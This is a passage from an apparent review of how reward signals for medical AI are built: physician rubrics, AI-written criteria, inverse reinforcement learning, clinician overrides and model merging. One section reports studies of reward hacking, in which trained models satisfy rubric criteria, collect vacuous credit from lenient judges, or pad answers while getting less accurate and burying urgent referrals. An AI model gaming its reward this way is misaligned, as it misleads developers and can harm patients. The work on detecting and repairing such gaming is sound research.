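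In consensus editing, unlike voting, either physician can block a criterion. This protects against one person's odd demands, but it also removes sound criteria that only one of them understands. All the rubrics eventually passed, even though physicians had split on nearly half of the preferences. Criteria may be easier to agree on than whole answers, but it may also be that contested criteria were dropped or that reviewers deferred to their colleagues. We can't tell from the acceptance rates which of these explains the result.

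In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) tried to separate unclear standards from real differences of opinion. They interviewed senior experts about specific AI answers, turned the experts' reasoning into written standards, and had other experts apply them. A senior expert settled ordinary disputes, and the researchers rewrote the standard when disputes recurred. When reasonable experts differed at a deeper level, a larger group decided, by majority vote if necessary. The researchers acknowledge that a single final label "collapses ambiguity" that may matter, and they plan to record that ambiguity in future.

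They tested the method on news, not medicine, and used the standards for evaluation rather than training. An AI judge built on the experts' standards identified unsuitable sources with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.03 and 0.30 for judges designed by two AI systems. The comparison overstates how much worse those two judges were, because the experts' standards also defined which sources counted as unsuitable. Still, it shows that an AI system given only a brief description of the task may not find the distinctions experts care about.

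### Letting AI write the criteria

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* tests this substitution in evaluating software that writes notes on patients' visits. For each of 823 cases, two clinicians and OpenAI's o3 wrote separate rubrics, and an AI judge used each rubric to rank the same ten notes. The study measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Without ties, a tau of 0.40 means that two rankings put 70% of pairs in the same order.

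For the first four versions of the software, clinicians' rubrics agreed more with each other than with o3's. For later versions, agreement between clinicians' rubrics and o3's was 0.42 to 0.46, slightly above the 0.38 to 0.43 between clinicians. By then the notes had improved so much that the median score was about 95% and at least a quarter of scores were 100%. When almost every note scores well, small differences decide the ranking, so clinicians' rubrics agree less with each other and that level of agreement is easier for o3 to match. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* attributes o3's apparent success partly to this effect and partly to better AI rubrics.

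The clinicians' rubrics also had to pass a test. Each clinician picked the best and worst of several notes, and the AI judge scored each three times using that clinician's rubric. The rubric passed only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed, so experts often fail to write criteria that reproduce their own judgment. The study didn't apply this test to o3's rubrics, but a developer could. Choosing two notes takes a clinician less work than writing a rubric.

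Developers without a clinician can use criteria that several AI models agree on. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each propose 20 to 30 criteria per question. A fourth model removed errors, grouped criteria with the same meaning, and kept only those that all three had proposed. Two medical experts who didn't know where the criteria came from rated 99.3% of the shared ones clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of those from a single model. A model trained on the shared criteria scored 32.7 on HealthBench's hardest questions, while one trained on the best single model's criteria scored 26.0.

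The experts' ratings cover only 17 questions and measure whether the surviving criteria are good, not whether important ones are missing. If only one model proposes a criterion about a rare drug interaction, the unanimity rule deletes it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that all three models may make the same mistake. Unanimity among AI models therefore has the same weakness as consensus among physicians, and the models may also have learned from much of the same text.

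The form of a criterion also affects how much raters agree. In *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025), Google researchers replaced broad rating scales with many specific yes-or-no questions about answers on metabolic health. Raters agreed more, as measured by the intraclass correlation. The longer list took too much time, so the researchers used Google's Gemini model to remove questions that didn't apply to the case. Gemini judged relevance correctly only 77% of the time, but agreement stayed high. Rating with the shortened list took less than half as long as with the full list, and was also faster than using the broad scales.

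As with HealthBench, agreement on marks doesn't mean that experts agree about medicine, because yes-or-no criteria move some of the disagreement from the people marking answers to the people choosing the criteria.

### Learning the criteria instead of the medicine

The main objection to rubric rewards is that a model can learn to satisfy the criteria without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. The model may exploit a judge's marking errors, or it may meet every criterion as written and still answer badly.

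In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions with either a weak or a strong AI judge. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of criteria, and the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that the whole panel rejected. That share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. The comparison in *Rubrics as Rewards* also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so some of the gains reported there may be ones that a stronger panel would reject.

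About 36% of the false marks were for criteria that the answer only partly satisfied, like the two-part criterion in the bicarbonate example. Another 35% were for points that the answer implied but never stated, and the remaining 29% were for something related to the criterion but not the same.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) examines the extreme case, called vacuous credit, in which a judge marks a criterion as met even though the answer completely lacks what the criterion requires. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether this varies by region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer only notes that guidelines vary by region, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

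To measure the problem, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had received credit and deleted the passages that earned it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When they deleted generic statements instead, the judges kept 93.1% and 95.0% of their marks, respectively. So the missing content made some difference, but most marks didn't depend on it. Even one such mark can reverse the direction of training. If the average reward in the bicarbonate example were 0.45, the lenient mark would lift the reckless answer from below average to above it, and GRPO would make that answer more likely.

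In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately made the reward flawed by adding a bonus for answers containing self-praise. Ordinary rubric training raised a small model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the bonus lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1.

A better judge doesn't solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had their three strongest models compare medical answers from before and after training with the strong judge. The three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.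 AI models made these judgments, so the results may partly reflect a dislike of long answers, but the trained model's answers also contained more false claims.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics were one-sided. About 90% of the weight was for including something in the answer, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. HealthBench's physician-written criteria are less lopsided, at 76% and 23%. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong.

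### Whether adding up points is the problem

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum, which lets a model make up for a missed decision by adding easy points. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on AI-written medical rubrics and used an AI judge to score coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that HealthBench's physicians had agreed on, such as stating an emergency referral clearly. The researchers kept these agreed criteria out of training.

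| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One overall score for the same criteria | 34.9 | 36.7 |

With the weighted sum, coverage rose by 5.5 points while appropriateness fell by more than half. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral in text.

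The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to see how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, and recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower it.

The proposed repair sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids the group's failure condition, such as delaying urgent care. This recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of lost appropriateness. Having the judge give one overall score based on the original criteria recovered almost as much, so strict grouping has no clear advantage.

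The bicarbonate example shows the limits of grouping. Say the three criteria about the safe dose and its reasons form one group, and the four about the calculation form another. If the judge marks correctly, the reckless answer completes neither group and scores 0, while the cautious answer still scores 0.49. But if the judge again overlooks the missing half of the two-part criterion, the reckless answer completes the calculation group and scores 0.51, as before. Grouping stops easy points from making up for an error in the same group, but not for an error in another group, and it still depends on accurate marking.

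Changing how the points combine, without changing the rubrics' wording, recovered between a third and two fifths of the lost appropriateness. That is good evidence that the weighted sum causes part of the loss. But even the best repair left the model 17 points below where it started on appropriateness, and much of that remaining loss could be because the rubrics fail to penalise bad content, the explanation Mahmoud and colleagues favour. The untrained model did well on this measure partly because it gave cautious answers that missed most of the case-specific criteria, so some of the loss may have come from the trained model saying more.

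### Other repairs, and catching the problem early

Zhu and colleagues penalise wrong statements. Their judge gives 1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content, and every criterion has equal weight. If the seven bicarbonate criteria were weighted equally, a yes-or-no judge would give both answers 3/7. With the three marks, the reckless answer would lose a point for its wrong dose and fall to 2/7. Switching to this scoring raised the result on HealthBench's hardest questions from 32.7 to 36.4. It also raised accuracy from 64.8% to 71.6% on PubMedQA, a test with fixed answers to questions about research papers. The model had scored 76.4% on PubMedQA before rubric training, so the training still left it worse at this task.

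To prevent vacuous credit, Fan and Yoon have the judge give each criterion separate scores for whether the answer satisfies it, contains the required content and supports it with evidence. Only the lowest score counts. Their full method also revises the rubrics during training and uses a small model to check whether key facts can be recovered from the answer. Qwen3-4B trained with the full method scored 13.0 for accuracy on HealthBench's hardest questions, compared with 10.6 with ordinary GRPO. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.2 points. Another training algorithm, with none of these additions, reached 13.3. Each result comes from one training run. The same judge also gives all three scores, so a single misreading of an answer could inflate all of them.

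Developers can also stop training before the damage builds up. The model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the weak judge did best on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. Lyu and colleagues usually stopped within 20 steps, when performance levelled off, which may have helped them avoid some of these problems.

Developers need a measure that the model isn't training on to know when to stop training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps of repeat runs with the weighted sum. The researchers could see this because they tested the model on 300 cases with physicians' criteria that they had kept out of training. A developer with only a few hundred physician-written rubrics might therefore do better to keep them for such checks and train on AI-written ones.

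## Rewards learned from experts' worked examples

Inverse reinforcement learning takes experts' worked examples and infers a reward that would lead a model to produce similar ones. Many experts struggle to write rubric criteria that reproduce their own judgments, but they can provide examples by doing their usual work, such as answering a patient's question or writing out the reasoning behind a diagnosis.

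### Why not simply imitate the experts?

The simplest way to use demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning, or imitation, which trains the model to predict each word the expert wrote. A model trained this way scored only 20.4% on HealthBench.

During imitation training, the model only continues text that an expert wrote. In use, it continues its own text, so an early mistake can put it in a situation that none of the examples cover, and more mistakes follow. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give the standard result that, in the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the answer's length, so doubling the length can quadruple the mistakes. If an expert corrected the model's own attempts throughout training, doubling the length would only double the mistakes, but this would take far more of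 the expert's time.

Imitation also gives the developer no separate reward for comparing new answers. Inverse reinforcement learning produces one by training two models in turn. The language model answers the same questions as the experts. A second model, called the discriminator, reads answers from both sources and estimates the probability D that each one came from an expert. The reward is:

reward = log D − log(1 − D)

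An answer that is equally likely to have come from either source has D = 0.5 and earns a reward of 0. The developer trains the language model on this reward, retrains the discriminator on the model's new answers, and repeats the cycle. Ideally, the cycle ends when the discriminator can do no better than chance.

### What happens when 60% of experts treat and 40% wait

With a perfect discriminator, the reward depends only on how often each side gives an answer:

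reward = log(experts' frequency / model's frequency)

Suppose 60% of experts would treat a patient with a borderline test result, and 40% would wait. If the model recommends each option half the time, treating earns log(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18, and waiting earns log(0.4/0.5), or about −0.22. The rewards change as the model does:

| How often the model treats | Reward for treating | Reward for waiting |
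|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.18 | −0.22 |
| 55% | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.15 | 0.29 |

If the developer keeps updating the discriminator, the model ends up matching the experts' 60/40 split and the reward vanishes. The model's output then still includes the minority's view, which a majority vote would have discarded.

If a developer instead saves the reward from the first row and keeps training against it, the model maximises its reward by treating every time, because this frozen copy always scores treating above waiting. Best-of-N selection has much the same effect: among 16 answers from the evenly split model, at least one almost certainly recommends treatment, and the user sees that one.

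The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model can prevent this, but only at the right strength. If the penalty has the same weight as the reward, the best policy under the frozen copy is exactly 60/40. With a tenth of that weight, the model treats 98% of the time.

Even a model that reproduces the experts' 60/40 split may be wrong for patients. If the 40% are mistaken about a fact, the model learns to repeat their mistake 40% of the time. If the experts pictured different patients, the model should ask for the missing details instead of choosing at random. If they differ in their tolerance for risk, the split represents the profession fairly, but chance decides which recommendation each patient gets. The discriminator also needs examples of the disagreement, and with one demonstration per question, it can learn the split only by pooling similar cases.

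### Medical reasoning written by AI

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) applied the method to questions from US and Indian medical exams, with about 7,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each training question came with a correct answer and the reasoning behind it. Language models wrote this reasoning and physicians only checked its quality, so the experiment doesn't show what a model can learn from reasoning that physicians write themselves. The study's only human-written demonstrations were for grade-school maths.

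A discriminator that only compared demonstrations with the model's answers could have learned to recognise the demonstrations' writing style, so Fanconi and colleagues counted the model's own reasoning as a good example whenever it reached the same final answer as the demonstration. Reasoning that reached a different answer counted as a bad example. They also used corrupted demonstrations as bad examples, having ChatGPT-5.2 write plausible reasoning that led to each wrong option.

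The discriminator was a copy of the language model, modified to output a score at each token (a word or part of a word) instead of predicting the next token. After 250 warm-up steps, the two models trained together for 400 more steps, with three discriminator updates for every language model update. The extra updates helped the discriminator keep up with the language model's changing answers.

The table gives the percentage of medical test questions that three small models answered correctly. The learned reward is the version that scores only the end of each answer. The last column gives the results when the models trained on a reward for matching the official answer.

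| Model | Imitation | Learned reward | Learned reward, best of 16 answers | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 70.1 | 69.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.9 | 71.8 |

In medicine, training on the learned reward raised two models' scores by less than two points compared with imitation, and lowered the third's by about as much. Each score has a margin of error of two to three points, so this is weak evidence that the learned reward is better than imitation for medicine. On grade-school maths, the learned reward beat imitation by about 14 to 16 points for all three models.

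Training with the answer key produced a better model than training with the learned reward in all three cases. Fanconi and colleagues present their method as a way to train without an answer key, but the difference is small here, because when a demonstration ends with the correct option, checking whether the model reached the same option is the same as using the key. An ordinary consultation has no option to match, so a developer would need another way to keep the discriminator from learning to judge by style.

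When experts disagree, matching answers also makes the reward keep favouring the majority, even after the model has matched the experts' split. If 60% of experts would treat and 40% would wait, and each question has one demonstration from a randomly chosen expert, a recommendation to treat matches it 60% of the time and a recommendation to wait 40%. Counting only the model's own answers, the ideal reward is about 0.41 for treating and −0.41 for waiting, however often the model recommends each option. Favouring the majority does little harm on exam questions with one correct answer, but it could suppress a defensible minority view in practice.

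A learned reward might also save experts time when they review AI reasoning. Fanconi and colleagues inserted single errors into correct maths solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in a reward that scored every token. With Llama3.1-8B, the sharpest drop was within one token of the error 65.8% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. If this also worked in medicine, a physician could go straight to the doubtful step, but the researchers measured it only on maths.

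### Learning from complete answers

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, treating each demonstration as preferred to the language model's current answer. They then trained the language model on that reward, collected its new answers and repeated the process. This method doesn't need a short final answer to match against.

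Zeng and colleagues trained a small model to summarise online posts using 10,000 examples written by a larger model. After the small model learned by imitation, GPT-4o preferred its summaries to the larger model's 24% of the time. After inverse reinforcement learning, this rose to 33%. The larger model had trained on human preference labels, so the small one learned from those labels indirectly, although Zeng and colleagues describe their method as alignment without explicit human preferences.

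In another experiment, they used a public collection of conversations to train a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been trained by imitation. Its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, rose from 5.37 to 6.60. SPIN, which also ranks demonstrations above the model's own answers but trains no separate reward model, scored 6.16 at best.

Zeng and colleagues also tested the reward model itself on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward picks the better of two answers:

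| Type of question | Before | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 37.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder chat | 50.1% | 62.7% |
| Reasoning | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Safety | 62.2% | 48.9% |

The average rose from 55.9% to 69.8%, but on safety the reward model became no better than chance. This is probably because it learns only from differences between the demonstrations and the model's answers. If few of the conversations involve dangerous requests, it can learn little about handling them. Physicians' demonstrations could leave the same gap if they consist mostly of good answers to routine questions.

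### A reward that people can read

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) made the discriminator simple enough to inspect. Their method, PARED, reduces each answer to eight numbers: its length, five measures of its topic, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from an AI judge. The discriminator gives a weight to each number, its square and each product of two different numbers, 44 weights in total. A person can check, for example, whether the reward favours long answers.

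Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations in the main experiment. It answered each request once for adults and once for children, and each audience had its own discriminator. Excluding ties, the table shows how often another AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 79.0% | 57.9% |
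| PARED alone | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| AI judge's scores as the reward | 72.4% | – |
| Imitation, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| Imitation, then the AI judge's scores | 73.8% | – |

With 4,000 demonstrations, PARED worked best when used after imitation. With 500, it did better than imitation even on its own, though the margins of error overlap. The result with 500 matters for specialist work, where a developer may not be able to afford more.

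It is harder to tell how much PARED learned from the demonstrations, because the AI judge's scores already reflect quality. Without imitation first, a plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores did as well as PARED. After imitation, PARED did much better than the average with this model, but the average did better with another small model, Gemma 3-4B (75.9% to 61.8%).

Wiliński and colleagues also found that training against a frozen reward can make a model's answers much too long. Their discriminator had given positive weights to length, so longer answers generally scored higher. When they trained the model against a frozen copy of the discriminator, its average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged only 532. By then, the discriminator rated an expert answer above one of the model's only 7.6% of the time. The model beat its original version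 in 58.1% of comparisons. When they kept updating the discriminator, it won 85.8% and its answers stayed near 648 tokens. After they removed length from the features, freezing did almost no harm, and the model won 83.7% of comparisons with the frozen reward and 84.6% with the updated one.

The small set of features also limits what the reward can learn. If two answers differ only in the dose of a drug, PARED can distinguish them only if the AI judge scores them differently. Separate discriminators could still preserve some disagreements between experts. A developer might learn one reward from emergency physicians and another from family doctors, as Wiliński and colleagues did for adults and children, but only if the developer knows which group each demonstration came from.

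### Sounding like the reference

The discriminator is trained to distinguish experts' answers from the model's, and style is often the easiest way to do so. Physicians may write two sentences where a model writes five paragraphs with headings. A discriminator that learns this difference rewards short answers even when they are wrong.

Fanconi and colleagues measured this shortcut in a small model trained on maths. When they labelled every demonstration good and every answer from the model bad, the trained model got 31% of test problems right. When they labelled the model's answers that matched the demonstrations as good, it got 56%. The correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47, and to 0.54 when they also added corrupted demonstrations.

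The medical evidence comes from models that answer questions about X-rays and other scans. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) uses direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model or discriminator. The model can still learn style in the same way, because developers often use a reference answer as the preferred one and the model's own answer as the rejected one.

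When they built pairs like this, the model got better at ranking the reference above its own answer, and its answers became about as short as the references, but its medical accuracy did not improve as much. They then tried pairs in which both answers had the same style and differed only in medical content. The table shows accuracy on open-ended questions from two collections of medical images.

| Training pairs | SLAKE | VQA-RAD |
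|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 47.5% | 40.5% |
| Reference preferred to the model's answer | 47.8% | 38.9% |
| Both answers in the reference's style | 52.4% | 44.2% |
| Both answers in the model's style | 55.4% | 39.5% |

Ordinary reference pairs barely improved scores on SLAKE and slightly lowered them on VQA-RAD, though they added two or three points on questions with a fixed set of answers. Matching the style helped more on SLAKE. On VQA-RAD, only the reference's short style helped, perhaps because the correct answers there are usually short.

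The researchers made pairs in the model's style by having an AI system change only the decisive phrase, such as "left lung" to "right lung". Experts could make similar pairs by correcting a few words in a draft instead of writing a new answer. This would probably take less time, and it would show the model which words were wrong.

### Corrections from ordinary clinical work

Clinicians already make corrections when they override an AI system's advice. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose treating each override as a preference for the clinician's decision over the system's recommendation. They developed the proposal from work on a live system at their company, Altitude, but they report no experiments and say validation is still under way.

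Overrides are attractive because they require no separate labelling time. Singh and colleagues estimate that 50 clinicians managing chronic diseases could produce 500,000 to 750,000 decisions on recommendations in six months. But this assumes each clinician makes 400 to 600 decisions a week, which leaves four to six minutes per decision in a 40-hour week with no other work. Clinicians would probably accept many recommendations quickly, without considering them carefully.

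Overrides are also hard to interpret. In the paper's main example, the system recommends starting an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that reduces hospital admissions for heart failure. Clinicians might override the advice for five reasons:

| Reason for the override | Example | What the system should change |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The patient has stopped taking their medicines, but the chart doesn't show it | Its record of the patient |
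| Clinical judgment | The patient's potassium is too high | The reward |
| Workload | The visit is too short to explain the drug | Nothing |
| Local rules | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | Its record of the clinic's rules |
| Lack of skill or confidence | A nurse practitioner has never started this drug | Its estimate of the clinician's skill |

An override should change the reward directly only when it reflects clinical judgment, but clinicians rarely record their reasons, so the system would have to infer them from patterns. If it treated every override as a clinical judgment, it could learn to stop giving good advice. Suppose the system recommends a drug, and 35 of 50 clinicians override the recommendation because they lack confidence, while 15 skilled clinicians accept it. If every clinician counts equally, the overrides outweigh the acceptances. Singh and colleagues would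 give skilled clinicians more weight, but if the weights work like votes, each skilled clinician would need more than 2.3 times the weight of each of the others to reverse the result.

They would estimate skill partly from how well the current reward predicts a clinician's decisions, so a clinician who disagrees with the reward for a good reason could look unskilled. They propose also checking the reward against what later happens to patients. But clinicians may refer sicker patients to a specialist, which would make referral look harmful even when it was the right decision.

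A mistaken reward could also prevent the feedback that would reveal the mistake. Once the system stops recommending a treatment, clinicians can no longer accept or override that advice, so a low override rate could look like success. Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally reintroducing recommendations the system has dropped, and comparing its advice with clinical guidelines.

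## Merging a general reward model with a specialist model

Developers can also add specialist knowledge to a reward model without much new work from experts. They can download models that have already learned to write specialist answers from medical texts, legal documents or experts' demonstrations. Because these models don't score answers, developers can combine one with a general reward model, which does but may know little medicine. This technique, called model merging, averages the two models' parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and requires no further training.

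In *DogeRM*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed merging a general reward model with a specialist model to avoid collecting preference labels from specialists. They tested the method on maths and programming.

### How the merge works

Their two models started as copies of Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. One copy became a general reward model. The other trained on worked maths solutions or on code. Each model has three parts:

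| Part | What it does | In the merged model |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Turn each token into a list of numbers | Weighted average (a token that only one model has keeps that model's numbers) |
| Transformer layers | Turn those numbers into a representation of the whole text | Weighted average |
| Final layer | Gives a score (reward model) or predicts the next token (specialist) | The reward model's scoring layer, unchanged |

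The formula for each averaged parameter is:

merged = λ × specialist + (1 − λ) × reward model

The mixing weight λ is between 0 and 1, and Lin and colleagues used 0.35 for their main results. Suppose one parameter was 0.50 in Llama 2, and training moved it to 0.70 in the maths model and to 0.40 in the reward model. The merged value is 0.35 × 0.70 + 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.505.

The merged model gets 35% of each change from maths training and 65% of each change from reward training. Adding these weighted changes to the starting value gives the same result: 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.20 − 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.505. In this example the weighted changes have opposite signs and almost cancel. He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) call a model's full set of changes its task vector in *MergeBench*, a comparison of merging methods.

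The two models need a shared starting point because the units inside a network have no fixed order. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that units in a layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing the network's output. Even a layer of ten units has 3.6 million equivalent orders. If one network responds to drug interactions in unit 12 and another does so in unit 400, averaging their parameters position by position mixes parameters with unrelated functions. Fine-tuned copies of the same model keep their units in the same places because fine-tuning changes each parameter only a little.

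Song and Zheng also give a limit on the damage from an equal average of two models:

loss of the average − average of the two losses ≤ (L / 8) × (distance between the models)²

Here L measures how sharply the loss can curve. Halving the distance between the models cuts the worst case to a quarter. But this assumes that both models do the same task, and the maths model never learned to work with a scoring layer. As λ rises, the representation becomes less like those the scoring layer learned to score, which may be why accuracy fell when λ was large.

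Sharing a base model doesn't always make a merge work, either. He and colleagues cite a merge of CodeLlama with Llama 2's chat version that performed much worse, although both models are built on Llama 2.

### Choosing the mixing weight

To choose λ, a developer tries several values on a small set of labelled pairs from the specialist field and keeps the one with the highest accuracy. Lin and colleagues tried values in steps of 0.05 and recommend values between 0.2 and 0.5. In a field like law, this is the step that needs experts, because they have to label the pairs. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took just under five minutes per preference, so 100 pairs would take about eight hours at that pace.

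A small set of pairs gives only a rough idea of the best λ. Lin and colleagues used pairs from a benchmark called Auto-J Eval, which, judging by their percentages, has only 32 maths pairs. Each pair would then change the score by about three percentage points, so the set is enough to rule out a bad λ but not to choose between 0.30 and 0.40.

They also trained the reward model on the same few pairs. Its accuracy on RewardBench's maths questions rose only from 68.2% to 68.7%, far less than it gained from merging. They made just one pass through the data at a low learning rate, so more passes or a higher rate might have worked better. Still, the result suggests that an expert's first hundred labels may be more useful for choosing λ than for training.

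### What improved and what didn't

The last two rows of the table show results for best-of-16 selection from the Llama 2 chat model's answers. GSM8K contains grade-school maths problems and MBPP contains short programming tasks. MetaMath and MAmmoTH are maths models.

| Test | Reward model alone | With MetaMath | With MAmmoTH | With code model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench maths | 68.2 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 71.8 |
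| RewardBench code | 78.9 | 85.7 | 84.1 | 84.3 |
| RewardBench harder chat | 47.6 | 44.5 | 44.7 | 45.6 |
| RewardBench safety | 44.6 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 43.9 |
| GSM8K, best of 16 | 35.3 | 40.7 | 40.5 | – |
| MBPP, best of 16 | 17.2 | – | – | 17.2 |

The large gains on RewardBench maths may overstate the improvement. Each pair contains a reference solution and a wrong solution by GPT-4, so a reward model could raise its score by preferring the style of the reference. The five-point gain on GSM8K is better evidence, because one model wrote all 16 answers.

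Style also explains little of the gain on code, because the wrong answer is usually the right program with a bug added. In one problem, a program has to count how many times a bucket must go down a well. The two answers are identical except that one rounds up and the other rounds down. Rounding up is correct, since a half-full bucket still takes a trip. The original reward model scored the wrong answer higher, and the version merged with the code model scored the right one higher.

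It's less clear that this improvement came from knowledge of programming. Lin and colleagues conclude that a maths model helps more with maths and a code model more with code. Their maths results are consistent with this, but MetaMath, a maths model, raised accuracy on RewardBench code slightly more than the code model did. Part of the benefit may therefore be a general improvement in following exact reasoning, which might help less with a question about drug doses.

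Lin and colleagues think there was no gain on MBPP because few of the 16 programs the reward model had to choose from were correct. They also generated the programs with very little randomness, so the 16 were probably much alike.

With another model family, Mistral, merging raised the RewardBench maths score from 55.0% to 85.0% but lowered the code score from 93.5% to 92.6%. The original model was already good at code, so it had little room to improve.

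The drops in harder chat and safety are small, and Lin and colleagues don't consider them significant. But both scores were below 50%, the level of random guessing, even before merging. Merging with Mistral also lowered the safety score, although it raised the harder chat score. A hospital would need to fix the general reward model's judgment of safety before adding medical knowledge to it.

All of these experiments used 7-billion-parameter models, and Lin and colleagues ran no reinforcement learning. Choosing the best of 16 answers puts much less optimization pressure on a reward model than thousands of training updates do, so these results don't show whether a merged reward model would keep detecting serious errors during training.

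### Later merged reward models

Later researchers have used merging to give reward models other abilities. *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (2025) describes merging a text-only reward model with a model that also reads images. The merged models could judge answers about images, and on one benchmark they beat general vision-language models with 90 billion parameters.

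*UMM-RM* (2025) tries to reduce reward hacking by splitting part of a reward model into several parallel sub-networks, training them, and averaging them back into one. A language model trained against the merged reward model showed less reward hacking, as measured by a larger reward model's scores, than one trained against an ordinary reward model. Machine-learning researchers call such sub-networks "experts", but no human specialist was involved.

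Neither project concerns a profession, and apparently nobody has published a merged reward model for medicine, law or security. Researchers have merged models that answer questions in some of these fields, and their results at least show whether averaging preserves specialist knowledge.

### Merged answering models in medicine, law and security

Merging a general model with a specialist one often improves performance in medicine. *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024), which introduced a widely used merging tool, reports that a merge of Meditron, a medical model, with Llama 2's chat version scored 1.5 to 3.3 points higher than the chat version on three medical benchmarks.

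Corbeil, Dada and colleagues (2025), in *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data*, merged on a larger scale. They trained five copies of Microsoft's small model Phi-3.5 mini on different material, such as clinical guidelines, medical encyclopedia articles and billing codes. They tested them on 12 sets of clinical tasks:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 mini | 36.5 |
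| Guidelines copy, before merging | 27.2 |
| Guidelines copy, merged with Phi-3.5 mini | 39.2 |
| Encyclopedia copy, merged with Phi-3.5 mini | 39.7 |
| All five copies in one model | 39.3 |

Training on guidelines alone made the model much worse, probably because it lost general skills such as following instructions. Merging it with the original restored those skills and kept some of the new knowledge. But merging all five copies weakened the narrowest expertise. On questions about billing codes, the merged model scored 10.6% higher than the encyclopedia copy, while the billing-code copy scored 36.9% higher than the encyclopedia copy. A merged reward model could lose rare knowledge in the same way, such as knowledge of rare drug interactions that a general judge would miss.

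Corbeil and colleagues had no suitable validation data for tuning the five-way merge, so they had GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions. This took no clinicians' time, but it meant tuning the mixture to an AI system's version of clinical knowledge.

Other medical projects have merged answering models. *MMedExpert-R1* (2026) describes merging a model trained on medical knowledge with one trained by reinforcement learning to reason. *Model Merging for Medical LVLMs* (2026) presents the first systematic comparison of merging methods for medical models that read images.

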